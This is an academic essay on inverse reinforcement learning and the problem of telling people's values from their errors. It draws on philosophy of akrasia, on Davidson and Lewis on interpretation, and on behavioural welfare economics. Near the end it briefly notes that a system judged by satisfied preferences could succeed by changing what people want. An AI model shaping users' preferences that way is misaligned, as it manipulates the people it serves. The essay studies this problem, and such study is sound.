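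Watson, however, has to explain why a person's judgments represent them any better than their second-order desires do. He answers that nobody can reject all their values at once, because a person can reject a value only from a point of view made up of other values. This seems right, but it shows only that people must have some values they don't reject. It doesn't show that any particular judgment is really theirs, or that their judgments reflect everything they value.

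Watson discusses attitudes that people absorb from their upbringing. Someone may feel that divorce is wicked, and feel guilty about leaving a marriage, without seeing anything that justifies staying in it. He doesn't count this as valuing marriage, because the feeling persists independently of the person's own judgment. But upbringing can shape the judgment as well as the feeling. Watson also concedes that people may have conflicts they can't resolve, and that it is something of a fiction to say that most people have a coherent view of the good life.

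Tamar Schapiro gives the deliberating part of the mind even more authority. She describes weak-willed people as giving up their role as deliberators and letting an "inner animal" take over, so that they arguably don't act at all. If she is right, an observer who watches Sam drink learns about his instincts but nothing about the ends he has adopted.

### Huckleberry Finn

The case of Huckleberry Finn is a problem for anyone who trusts people's judgments over their impulses. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped slavery. Huck believes he is wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, by helping Jim, so he sets out to report him. When he meets men hunting for runaway slaves, he can't bring himself to do it. He leads them to believe that the man on his raft is his father and has smallpox, so they keep away. Huck still thinks he was wrong not to report Jim.

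Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this inverse akrasia. In a passage quoted in Llobera's *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona* (2017), they define it as acting against one's best judgment when the action is better than the one judged best. Huck based his judgment of what he ought to do mainly on Miss Watson's property rights and took no account of his affection for Jim, so the judgment left out much of what he cared about.

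Arpaly also gives the more ordinary example of Emily, who has always thought that she should get a PhD in chemistry. Whenever she reconsiders, she dismisses her growing restlessness and sadness and decides to persevere. But her talents don't suit a career in chemistry, and the people who thrive on the programme are very different from her. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgment and may not understand why. Arpaly thinks quitting is still the rational thing to do, because it fits more of Emily's beliefs and desires than staying would. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief", she writes, and it can be as badly mistaken as any other.

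She doesn't claim that acting against one's judgment is ever faultless. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes her as saying that following a bad judgment can make someone significantly irrational when defying it would make them only trivially irrational.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that Huck and Emily still reason badly, since each concludes that they should do one thing and then does another. They may well be right, but this doesn't save the observer's rule, because a fault in someone's reasoning doesn't show which of the two conflicting things they value. If Huck values his loyalty to Jim, the rule wrongly classifies it as an error and treats a principle he absorbed from a slave-owning society as his value.

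Watson might answer that Huck's belief about property is only a product of his upbringing, like an unhappily married person's feeling that divorce is wicked. But Huck sees his belief as justified, whereas the married person sees nothing to justify the feeling. On Watson's own account, this makes it hard to deny that the belief is Huck's own judgment.

We might also favour loyalty over property rights because we value loyalty too, and then describe it as Huck's real value. Arpaly's standard is how well an action fits the person's other beliefs and desires, which the observer doesn't have to share. But applying it requires some way to count and weigh those beliefs and desires. If a long-term addict has organised their friendships, work and daily routine around a drug, taking it might fit their other desires better than quitting would, even though they sincerely wish they could give it up.

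An observer who always trusted impulses over judgments would do no better, because the unwilling addict's impulse is to take the drug. A helper who strengthened people's self-control would help the addict abstain, but would also help Huck hand over Jim and help Emily stay in a chemistry laboratory.

### How an IRL method would interpret each case

The table shows what an observer would infer about these people under three behavioural models: the optimal model, Boltzmann-rationality (the noisy model) and a two-motive model that resembles Peysakhovich's. The two-motive model assumes that people value what they plan in advance, and that any change at the moment of choice comes from a passing motive. The entries follow from the models' assumptions, not from experiments.

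| Case | Optimal model | Noisy model | Two-motive model | Trace in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion: an addict books treatment but takes the drug nearly every day | The drug is best, and booking has some value of its own | The drug is much better, and booking was probably a slip | Abstaining is better, and a craving overrides it | Attempts to stop, which a willing addict wouldn't make |
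| Weakness against judgment: Sam plans an early night but drinks, thinking it worse | Drinking is at least as good | Drinking is probably better, but one evening is weak evidence | The early night is better | A dropped plan, but no sign of what he thought while drinking |
| Broken resolution: the runner feels lazy and decides that rest is better | Resting is at least as good | Resting is probably better, but one evening is weak evidence | Running is better | The same as for Sam |
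| Change of mind: a runner learns that running harms their knees and stops for good | Resting is better once they know | Resting is better once they know | Running is better, if every dropped plan counts as a lapse | They stop planning to run |
| Whim: someone runs or rests as they feel like it | They don't care which | Whichever they do more often is slightly better | Nothing clear, since they never plan | No plans and no attempts to control themselves |
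| Reverse case: Huck sets out to report Jim but protects him | Protecting Jim is at least as good | Protecting Jim is probably better, but one occasion is weak evidence | Reporting Jim is better, and sympathy got in the way | Whether he protects Jim on other occasions |

Sam and the lazy runner differ only in what they think while they act. Both make a plan and drop it when the time comes, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell which of them acted against their own judgment. Watching for longer may not help, because if the runner's excuse disappears along with the laziness, the runner will make the same resolution next week, just as Sam will plan another early night.

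The noisy model gives cake the same advantage on the hungry evenings, too, whether the person was compelled, was weak-willed or came to believe each time that cake was the better choice. Only pure whim looks unlikely, because someone who chose without regard to hunger wouldn't take cake so much more often when hungry.

Compulsion is also hard to tell apart from a strong preference. Suppose an unwilling addict values abstaining 2 more than the drug, but his craving adds 6 to the drug's side, for a net pull of 4 towards the drug. A willing addict values the drug 4 more than abstaining. With β = 1, both take it about 98% of the time. If the price rises by an amount worth 3 to each of them, both take it about 73% of the time. No change in price would reveal which of them is unwilling, because their choices depend only on the net pull.

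Offering an addict a pill that permanently removed the craving might reveal whether he is willing or unwilling, since the unwilling addict has a reason to take it that the willing addict lacks. Watson similarly points out that an unwelcome desire gives someone a reason to get rid of it, either by satisfying it or by some other means, such as a tranquilliser or a cold shower. However, the unwilling addict might be unable to bring himself to take the pill, and someone who enjoys the drug might take the pill to save money.

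Telling compulsion from weakness is harder still. Watson admits that his distinction between valuing and desiring doesn't separate them, and thinks this would require a careful account of what it means for a desire to be strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Heather regards addiction as a special kind of akrasia, in which people consistently act against both their judgments and their resolutions. Edmund Henden disagrees, partly because many addicts make an effort that would normally be enough to abstain. He also notes that addicts may keep taking a drug out of habit when they no longer enjoy it. An observer can see some of the effort to abstain, for example when someone throws away their supply, but if a person resists for an hour and then gives in, their choices may not show the struggle.

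For Huck, more observation might make the two-motive model's conclusion worse. If he repeatedly set out to report Jim but protected him instead, an observer using the noisy model would grow more confident that Huck values Jim's freedom. An observer using the two-motive model would treat each act of protection as a lapse, and so grow more confident that Huck wants to turn Jim in.

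## Assumptions and further evidence that can tell values from errors

Most readers of *Huckleberry Finn* are sure that Huck cares about Jim, although his actions also fit a boy who wants to hand Jim over and keeps losing his nerve. Readers have more evidence than his actions, because Huck tells them what he thinks and feels. They also make assumptions about him, for instance that his sympathy is more than a passing weakness. Philosophers of language studied such assumptions long before IRL existed, because a stranger's words are as ambiguous as their actions.

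### Charity towards a stranger

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows no German and hears Kurt say "Es regnet". The words might mean that it is raining, which Kurt believes because he can see the rain, or they might mean that the sun is shining, in which case Kurt is mistaken about the weather. If the interpreter may ascribe any beliefs to Kurt, his words could mean anything, just as any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything.

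Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which is to assume that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He later extended it from beliefs to values, so that the interpreter also has to judge that most of what Kurt wants is worth wanting. He thought that if we found someone's attitudes mostly false and incoherent, we would have no grounds for saying that they had beliefs and desires at all, so he didn't regard charity as kindness or as a guess about human nature.

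David Lewis's paper "Radical Interpretation" (1974) sets a similar task. An interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in any situation, and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Most of Lewis's constraints on the answer concern language, but two apply directly to planners and rewards:

- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
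- Charity: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, given his history.

Taking Karl's history into account improves on simply maximising agreement between his attitudes and ours. The interpreter should ascribe to him the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, and desires that could have grown from basic values like ours. If Karl walks to a café that closed last month, the interpreter can ascribe to him the false belief that it is open, because he had no way of knowing it had closed.

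Rationalisation excludes the indifferent planner, which ignores what Karl wants, and the anti-greedy planner, which always picks the worst option. It also counts heavily against the planner that picks the worse snack whenever Karl isn't hungry. Charity excludes bizarre rewards. In a later paper, Lewis gave the example of wanting to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case wanting to live for an even number of weeks. Someone born on a Tuesday would behave the same way with this desire as with the ordinary desire to live long, but nobody has any reason to want what it describes.

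Two explanations of the hungry snacker's behaviour remain. The person may want cake when hungry and fruit otherwise, and always choose what they want. Or they may value fruit more every evening but give in to cake when hungry. Rationalisation favours the first explanation because it involves no lapses. Charity could favour either, depending on whether the interpreter thinks a hungry person ought to want cake. The two principles rule out absurd explanations, but they don't settle which of these two is right, which is what someone shopping for the person needs to know.

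Lewis wrote that if someone proved that the known constraints allowed two very different perfect interpretations, it would only show that we hadn't found all the constraints.

Charity also depends on who is interpreting. A slave-owner who interpreted Huck's behaviour charitably would credit him with respect for property and attribute his protection of Jim to weakness.

### Normative assumptions in practice

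Charity and rationalisation are examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They hope researchers can find a minimal set of these and infer the rest from data. They treat the assumptions only as priors that people share, so the assumptions could be wrong. Davidson and Lewis, however, thought that such principles partly define what it is to have beliefs and desires. On their view, an interpretation of someone that satisfied all the principles could not miss some further fact about what that person wants.

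Their poker example shows how much even a small assumption can help us infer what someone wants. Alice calls either because she wants Bob's money or because she wants him to win hers. Given the cards she can see, the chance that Bob holds the two remaining tens is 1 in 990 if all his possible hands are equally likely, so if Alice relies on the cards, she will be almost certain that she'll win. Reading her program could show that she relies on them, but to conclude that she wants the money, we also have to assume that she acts rationally on her estimate. Without that assumption, she might want Bob to win and have confused calling with folding.

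Economists make similar assumptions when they correct people's choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a method by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who assume that people prefer more money to less. Suppose someone would rather win $10 if a fair coin lands heads than have a 60% chance of $10. Since the prize is the same, the economist concludes that the person overestimates the chance of heads, and works out what they would choose if they knew the right probability. The method would fail for someone who enjoys betting on heads.

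Han Bleichrodt and colleagues propose a more ambitious correction for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered questions about hypothetical treatments, but the answers contradict expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The doctor estimates how far the patient distorted probabilities and gave losses extra weight, then removes both effects. This assumes that the extra weight on losses is a bias, but a patient who dreads going blind might say it reflects what they care about.

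### What people say they value

The observer could ask people what they value. When Sam says that it would be best to abstain but that he is drinking anyway, he reveals that he is acting against his own judgement, which his drinking alone could not show. What people say can also distinguish willing from unwilling addicts, and reveal wishes that someone has never had a chance to act on.

To use such statements, the observer has to assume that people are sincere, know what they value and understand the question as intended. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which students valued a coffee mug. The median was $3.12 when students were asked to choose between the mug and money, and $7.12 when they already had the mug and were asked about selling it. The difference seems irrational, but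 the experiment doesn't show which figure is wrong.

Asking people how happy they are has a similar problem, because their answers depend on which part of their life they happen to be thinking about. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own rationality are just as changeable, so an observer can't simply leave the decision to them.

Huck would sincerely say that he ought to report Jim, which would mislead an observer about his values. Arpaly's case against trusting people's judgments applies equally to what they say.

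### Regret

Regret usually comes after a craving has passed and the person knows how things turned out. If someone regrets eating cake nearly every time but never regrets eating fruit, this is some evidence that eating the cake was a lapse.

An observer who treats regret as evidence of a mistake has to assume that the regret is about the choice rather than its outcome. Someone who loses a sensible bet may regret it without having made a mistake. The observer also has to trust the later mood over the earlier one. A person with a hangover feels the headache but no longer the pleasure of the party, and may be as bad at imagining that pleasure as they were at imagining the headache the night before.

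Evidence from regret also depends on when the observer asks about it. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found in 2006 that regret about indulging fades over time, while regret about missing out on pleasures grows. An observer who asked people the next morning might therefore conclude that they value restraint, but might conclude the opposite after asking years later.

Regret can be badly misleading. People with anorexia, for example, may bitterly regret eating an ordinary meal. A lack of regret can mislead too, since a man whom a recommendation system has led to believe conspiracy theories may be glad it did.

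### Tying one's own hands

Some people remove temptations in advance, for instance by keeping cake out of the house. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model of this in 2001, in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it. Each option x has a commitment value u(x), which is how good it looks from a distance, and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu is

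max (u(x) + v(x)) − max v(y)

where x and y range over the options on the menu. The person later takes the option with the highest u + v, and the cost of self-control is the difference between the strongest temptation on the menu and that of the option they take.

Let fruit have u = 3 and v = 0, and cake u = 0 and v = 2. A house with only fruit is worth 3, and a house with only cake is worth 0. With both in the house, the person takes the fruit, because 3 is more than 2, but resisting the cake subtracts 2, so the house is worth only 1. They would therefore give up as much as 2 to keep the cake out, although they would never have eaten it. An observer who watched only what they ate could not tell that the cake tempted them. If the cake's v were 4, they would eat the cake, and a house with both would be worth no more than a house with only cake.

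In standard economic theory, an extra option can't make anyone worse off, because they can ignore it. A preference for the shorter menu is therefore evidence of temptation, if the person has no other reason for it, such as a dislike of having to choose. To conclude that u is what the person values, the observer must also assume that no passing motive influenced the choice of menu. Gul and Pesendorfer don't assume this. In their model, the person has a single consistent preference over menus, and the effort of resisting temptation makes the person worse off, so giving in needn't be a mistake.

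Declining to make a commitment is weak evidence of what a person values. When Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later, 11% accepted. The others may have been happy to smoke, but they may also have expected to quit without help, or to fail the test and lose their money.

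People can also commit themselves to the wrong thing. Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is and feels better, but then tears it up. If he had posted it, an observer who relied on commitments would have concluded that he valued returning Jim to her.

### Other people's verdicts

Observers may notice errors that a person misses in their own behaviour, since people are partly blind to their own biases. Observers also know a lot about what people usually want. In the restaurant study, for instance, most of the human judges based their view of the agent's preferences on more than how often it ate at each place.

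An observer who relies on such verdicts must assume that the judges know the person's situation and apply standards the person would accept. Agreement between judges is weak evidence of this, because they may all share a mistaken assumption. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Many doctors and families treated same-sex desires as symptoms, and some people who had those desires agreed. An observer who consulted more judges from that society would have become more confident of the wrong answer.

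### Statements, corrections and demonstrations as choices

All of this evidence consists of things people do, so an observer might analyse it all in the same way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes this for robots that learn what people want. It treats a demonstration, a push on the robot's arm or a spoken instruction as a choice the person made from a set of options.

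A robot's reward function gives numbers to trajectories, meaning whole courses of action, and a sentence isn't a trajectory. The robot therefore needs a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory or a range of them. In the simplest case, the probability that the person chooses option c is proportional to

exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where r is the reward for the trajectory. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to anything a person might do to influence the robot.

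When someone switches the robot off, for example, they choose between pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing corresponds to one in which it carries on. The robot can infer that the person probably prefers the first trajectory, and avoid similar situations in future. When someone pushes the robot's arm, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and the grounding function smoothly bends the planned path to pass through the arm's new position.

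When a person gives an instruction, the options are the other things they might have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still. An untrodden carpet is also evidence of what people value, because they must have taken the trouble to walk around it.

The robot combines evidence by multiplying the probabilities of each piece, with a separate β for each kind of evidence. It can also choose which kind to ask for. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons between two trajectories became more useful later. People's choice between kinds of feedback is also informative, since someone who switches the robot off has decided against merely correcting it.

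The robot rarely sees the set of options a person is choosing from, so it may get that set wrong. If someone lets the robot carry on because they can't find the button to stop it, the robot will wrongly infer that they approve. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### Whether more kinds of evidence solve the problem

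Each kind of evidence needs its own model of error, so combining them can bring back the original difficulty of telling values from errors. Let θ be how much better fruit is than cake for the person when hungry. On the 40 hungry evenings, they took cake 28 times, which suggests θ is negative. Suppose the observer also asked them ten times which they prefer when hungry, and they said fruit nine times, which suggests θ is positive.

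If the observer estimates both β's from the data and requires them to be zero or more, the best fit sets one of them to zero, so the observer ignores that kind of evidence. The observer ignores what the person ate if nine out of ten answers favour fruit, but ignores what they said if only eight do. A single answer should not determine whether to trust someone's words or their actions.

If β can be negative, meaning that people tend to pick the worse option, two explanations fit all the data equally well. Either fruit is better and the person chooses badly when hungry, or cake is better and the person says the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's negation argument contains the same pair of explanations. Their theorems already cover evidence from what a person would say, regret or sign, because a complete policy includes all of it.

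Still, the extra evidence can let the observer assume less. Suppose the observer assumes only that what people say in calm moments is right more often than not. Then β for statements is positive, so the observer can infer that fruit is better and that the person tends to choose the worse snack when hungry, without assuming anything about hunger. Shah and colleagues' observer similarly used tasks with known rewards to learn how people plan.

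When different kinds of evidence agree, they are most informative if their errors have different causes. Suppose that a statement in favour of fruit, regret about eating cake and a decision to keep cake out of the house are each four times as likely if the person values fruit more than if they don't. If the errors are independent, all three together are 64 times as likely. But if the person grew up ashamed of eating cake, the shame could produce all three, and together they might be no stronger evidence than one alone.

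### Setting aside suspect choices

Economists who assess policies also have to decide which of people's inconsistent choices to respect. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from a cautious rule under which, roughly, one option counts as better for someone than another only if they never choose the second when the first is available. Under weak assumptions, this ranking has no cycles. Any criterion that distinguishes between more options sometimes overrules what people choose. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents the approach's lack of unverifiable assumptions about people's true aims as an advantage.

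However, the rule often gives no answer. The person in the example sometimes chooses fruit and sometimes cake, so neither counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest that a planner could exclude choices made in suspect conditions, meaning those that impair someone's ability to pay attention, process information or do what they intend.

If the planner decides that hunger is such a condition, 58 evenings of fruit and two of cake remain. The strict rule still gives no answer unless the planner finds a reason to delete those two evenings as well. Another planner might think that guilt distorts the person's choices when they aren't hungry. That planner would delete those 60 evenings and keep the other 40, when the person mostly chose cake.

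Much therefore depends on who decides which conditions are suspect. Some cases are easy. An American who looks the wrong way before stepping into a London road doesn't want to be hit by a bus. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they pay more than necessary for exactly the same electricity. Psychologists can help with harder cases by showing how a condition affects attention. Hunger, for example, directs attention towards food, but whether this impairs or improves a hungry person's judgment depends on what they ought to be attending to. Similarly, we need to know what someone intends to do before we can tell whether a condition stops them from doing it.

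The planner also has to decide what counts as the same option. Bernheim and Rangel separate the objects of choice from "ancillary conditions", which may affect behaviour but which the planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. If cake for a hungry person is a different object from cake for someone who has just eaten, the person in the example has hardly been inconsistent. Letting people choose which conditions to set aside would respect their wishes, but it would rely on what they say.

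### Whether there is a rational agent inside

All these methods assume that removing a person's errors would reveal settled preferences. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and argue that it treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell.

Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, suggest that the manager should arrange the food according to what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner who has all of these but otherwise feels exactly as Joe does, and ask whether the display would affect him.

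They think it could. SuperReasoner knows precisely how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. If nothing else determines it, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever snack is in front. If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and we couldn't discover it by studying Joe.

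This is a good objection to the claim that perfect reasoning always reveals a hidden preference. However, Infante and colleagues only suppose that the comparison between cake and fruit is undetermined, and they show that this is coherent but not that it is common. Joe's choice depends on where the food is on the counter, which nobody thinks is a reason to eat it, whereas hunger may well be a reason.

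They also reject the idea that the inner agent is the slow, deliberate system 2, whose reward Peysakhovich took to be the dieter's true utility. The fast system evolved first and must once have worked alone, and the slow one seems mainly to help when the fast one runs into difficulty. So there is no particular reason to expect system 2 to have complete and consistent preferences of its own.

The statistician Leonard Savage recorded what happened when he reflected on an inconsistency in his own preferences. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. This pair of preferences, known as the Allais paradox, violates the theory that Savage defended.

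Savage then imagined that one of 100 numbered tickets decided each gamble. In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 gave the same prize whichever gamble he chose, and tickets 1 to 11 offered the same choice in both situations. He decided that the other tickets were irrelevant and reversed his second preference. He thought he had corrected an error. But he could also have restored consistency by reversing his first preference, so perhaps he formed a new preference that suited his theory.

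In reply to Infante and colleagues, *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification can be explained without an inner agent. The paper distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality, which is usually understood as coherence between a person's attitudes, and bases its explanation on the structural kind. This makes purification less mysterious, but the students who valued a mug at $3.12 or $7.12 could become coherent by settling on either figure, so a helper couldn't tell from coherence alone which to use.

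Defenders of Bernheim and Rangel's approach can say that it starts from choices and so never relied on hidden preferences. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that their framework withstands Sugden's criticism, and Bernheim (2021) answers him in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*. Sugden (2021) maintains that most work in the field still relies implicitly on an inner rational agent, and that people's opportunities take priority over their welfare. A helper who followed him would presumably buy both snacks and let the person choose. That would suit Joe but burden someone who pays to keep cake out of the house.

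### Preferences made from reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several standards, such as taste and health, weighs these against each other as far as possible, and then decides what to do. An IRL observer sees only the final choice. If someone eats cake, the observer can't tell whether they misjudged how healthy it was, gave health little weight or acted hastily.

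Weighing values against each other may sometimes fail because they have no common scale. Their example is someone who has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. Perhaps neither option is better, yet they are not equally good either. Behaviour can give some evidence of this. If someone seemed equally drawn to both, an observer who assumed β = 1 would infer that the options were equal, and predict an 88% chance that the person would move if offered a job worth 2 in the secure country. If the person remained just as torn after the offer, a single reward function would describe their behaviour badly, unless they were choosing almost at random.

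To separate errors from values, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality, which means that people make good use of their limited time and computing power. Habits, for instance, may be a sensible way to avoid costly planning. Assuming resource rationality limits the possible planners and gives the observer reason to put more weight on decisions that people thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope it may also avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with preferring simple explanations.

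It excludes a planner that works hard to do the worst possible thing, but only because the observer assumes that people use their resources to get what they want. It doesn't exclude the theory that people want to do exactly what they do, so the observer also has to restrict the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to derive priors on planners from such ideas. Longer thought also isn't always more reliable, since Emily thought about her chemistry degree many times and kept reaching the wrong conclusion.

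If people construct their preferences as they go along, a helper's questions and suggestions may help shape those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a system judged only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express could succeed by changing what they want.

### Inferring values from other values

Even an observer with a perfect model of error would see people act on only a few of their values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, shares this value. He can infer this because a scorpion would threaten things nearly everyone values, such as their health.

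His proposal is to infer values from other values in the way that IRL infers them from actions. The value of an outcome o is what it is worth in itself plus the difference that the person believes it makes to other outcomes they care about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Suppose Miriam thinks that a vaccination would reduce her risk of flu from 20% to 5%, and that having flu is worth −10 to her. The vaccination is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 as a means of avoiding flu. If the injection itself is worth −1, the total is 0.5 and she will have it. Now suppose an observer knows her beliefs and how much she dislikes injections, but not how much she dislikes flu. If she has the injection, the observer can infer that flu is at least as bad for her as −1/0.15, or about −6.7. The observer can then predict that she will also avoid a colleague who has flu, without having seen her do so.

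De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL obscures this structure, because a typical method would infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. This criticism is partly unfair, since a Markov decision process distinguishes an action's immediate reward from its later benefits. But he is right that someone's choices in one environment often can't show which of the two explains them, whereas asking Miriam why she wanted the injection might.

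The proposal assumes that people's values fit together rationally, that a single scale measures them all, and that the observer knows the person's beliefs about what leads to what. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected values. That evidence would not show that people keep their values consistent with one another, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single scale measures them all. People also come to love things they first did for another purpose. Someone who started running for their health might keep running after learning that it did them no good, and an observer who treated running only as a means would call this a mistake.

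Knowing how someone's values depend on each other can help an observer find errors that rest on false beliefs. If a person smokes only because they think it is harmless, the observer can work out that they would stop if they knew the truth. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a helper should act on what such a person wants now or on what they would want if better informed. His method also helps less when two basic values conflict. If someone values both pleasure and health for their own sake, an observer can trace every other preference back to these two and still not know whether eating cake was a mistake.
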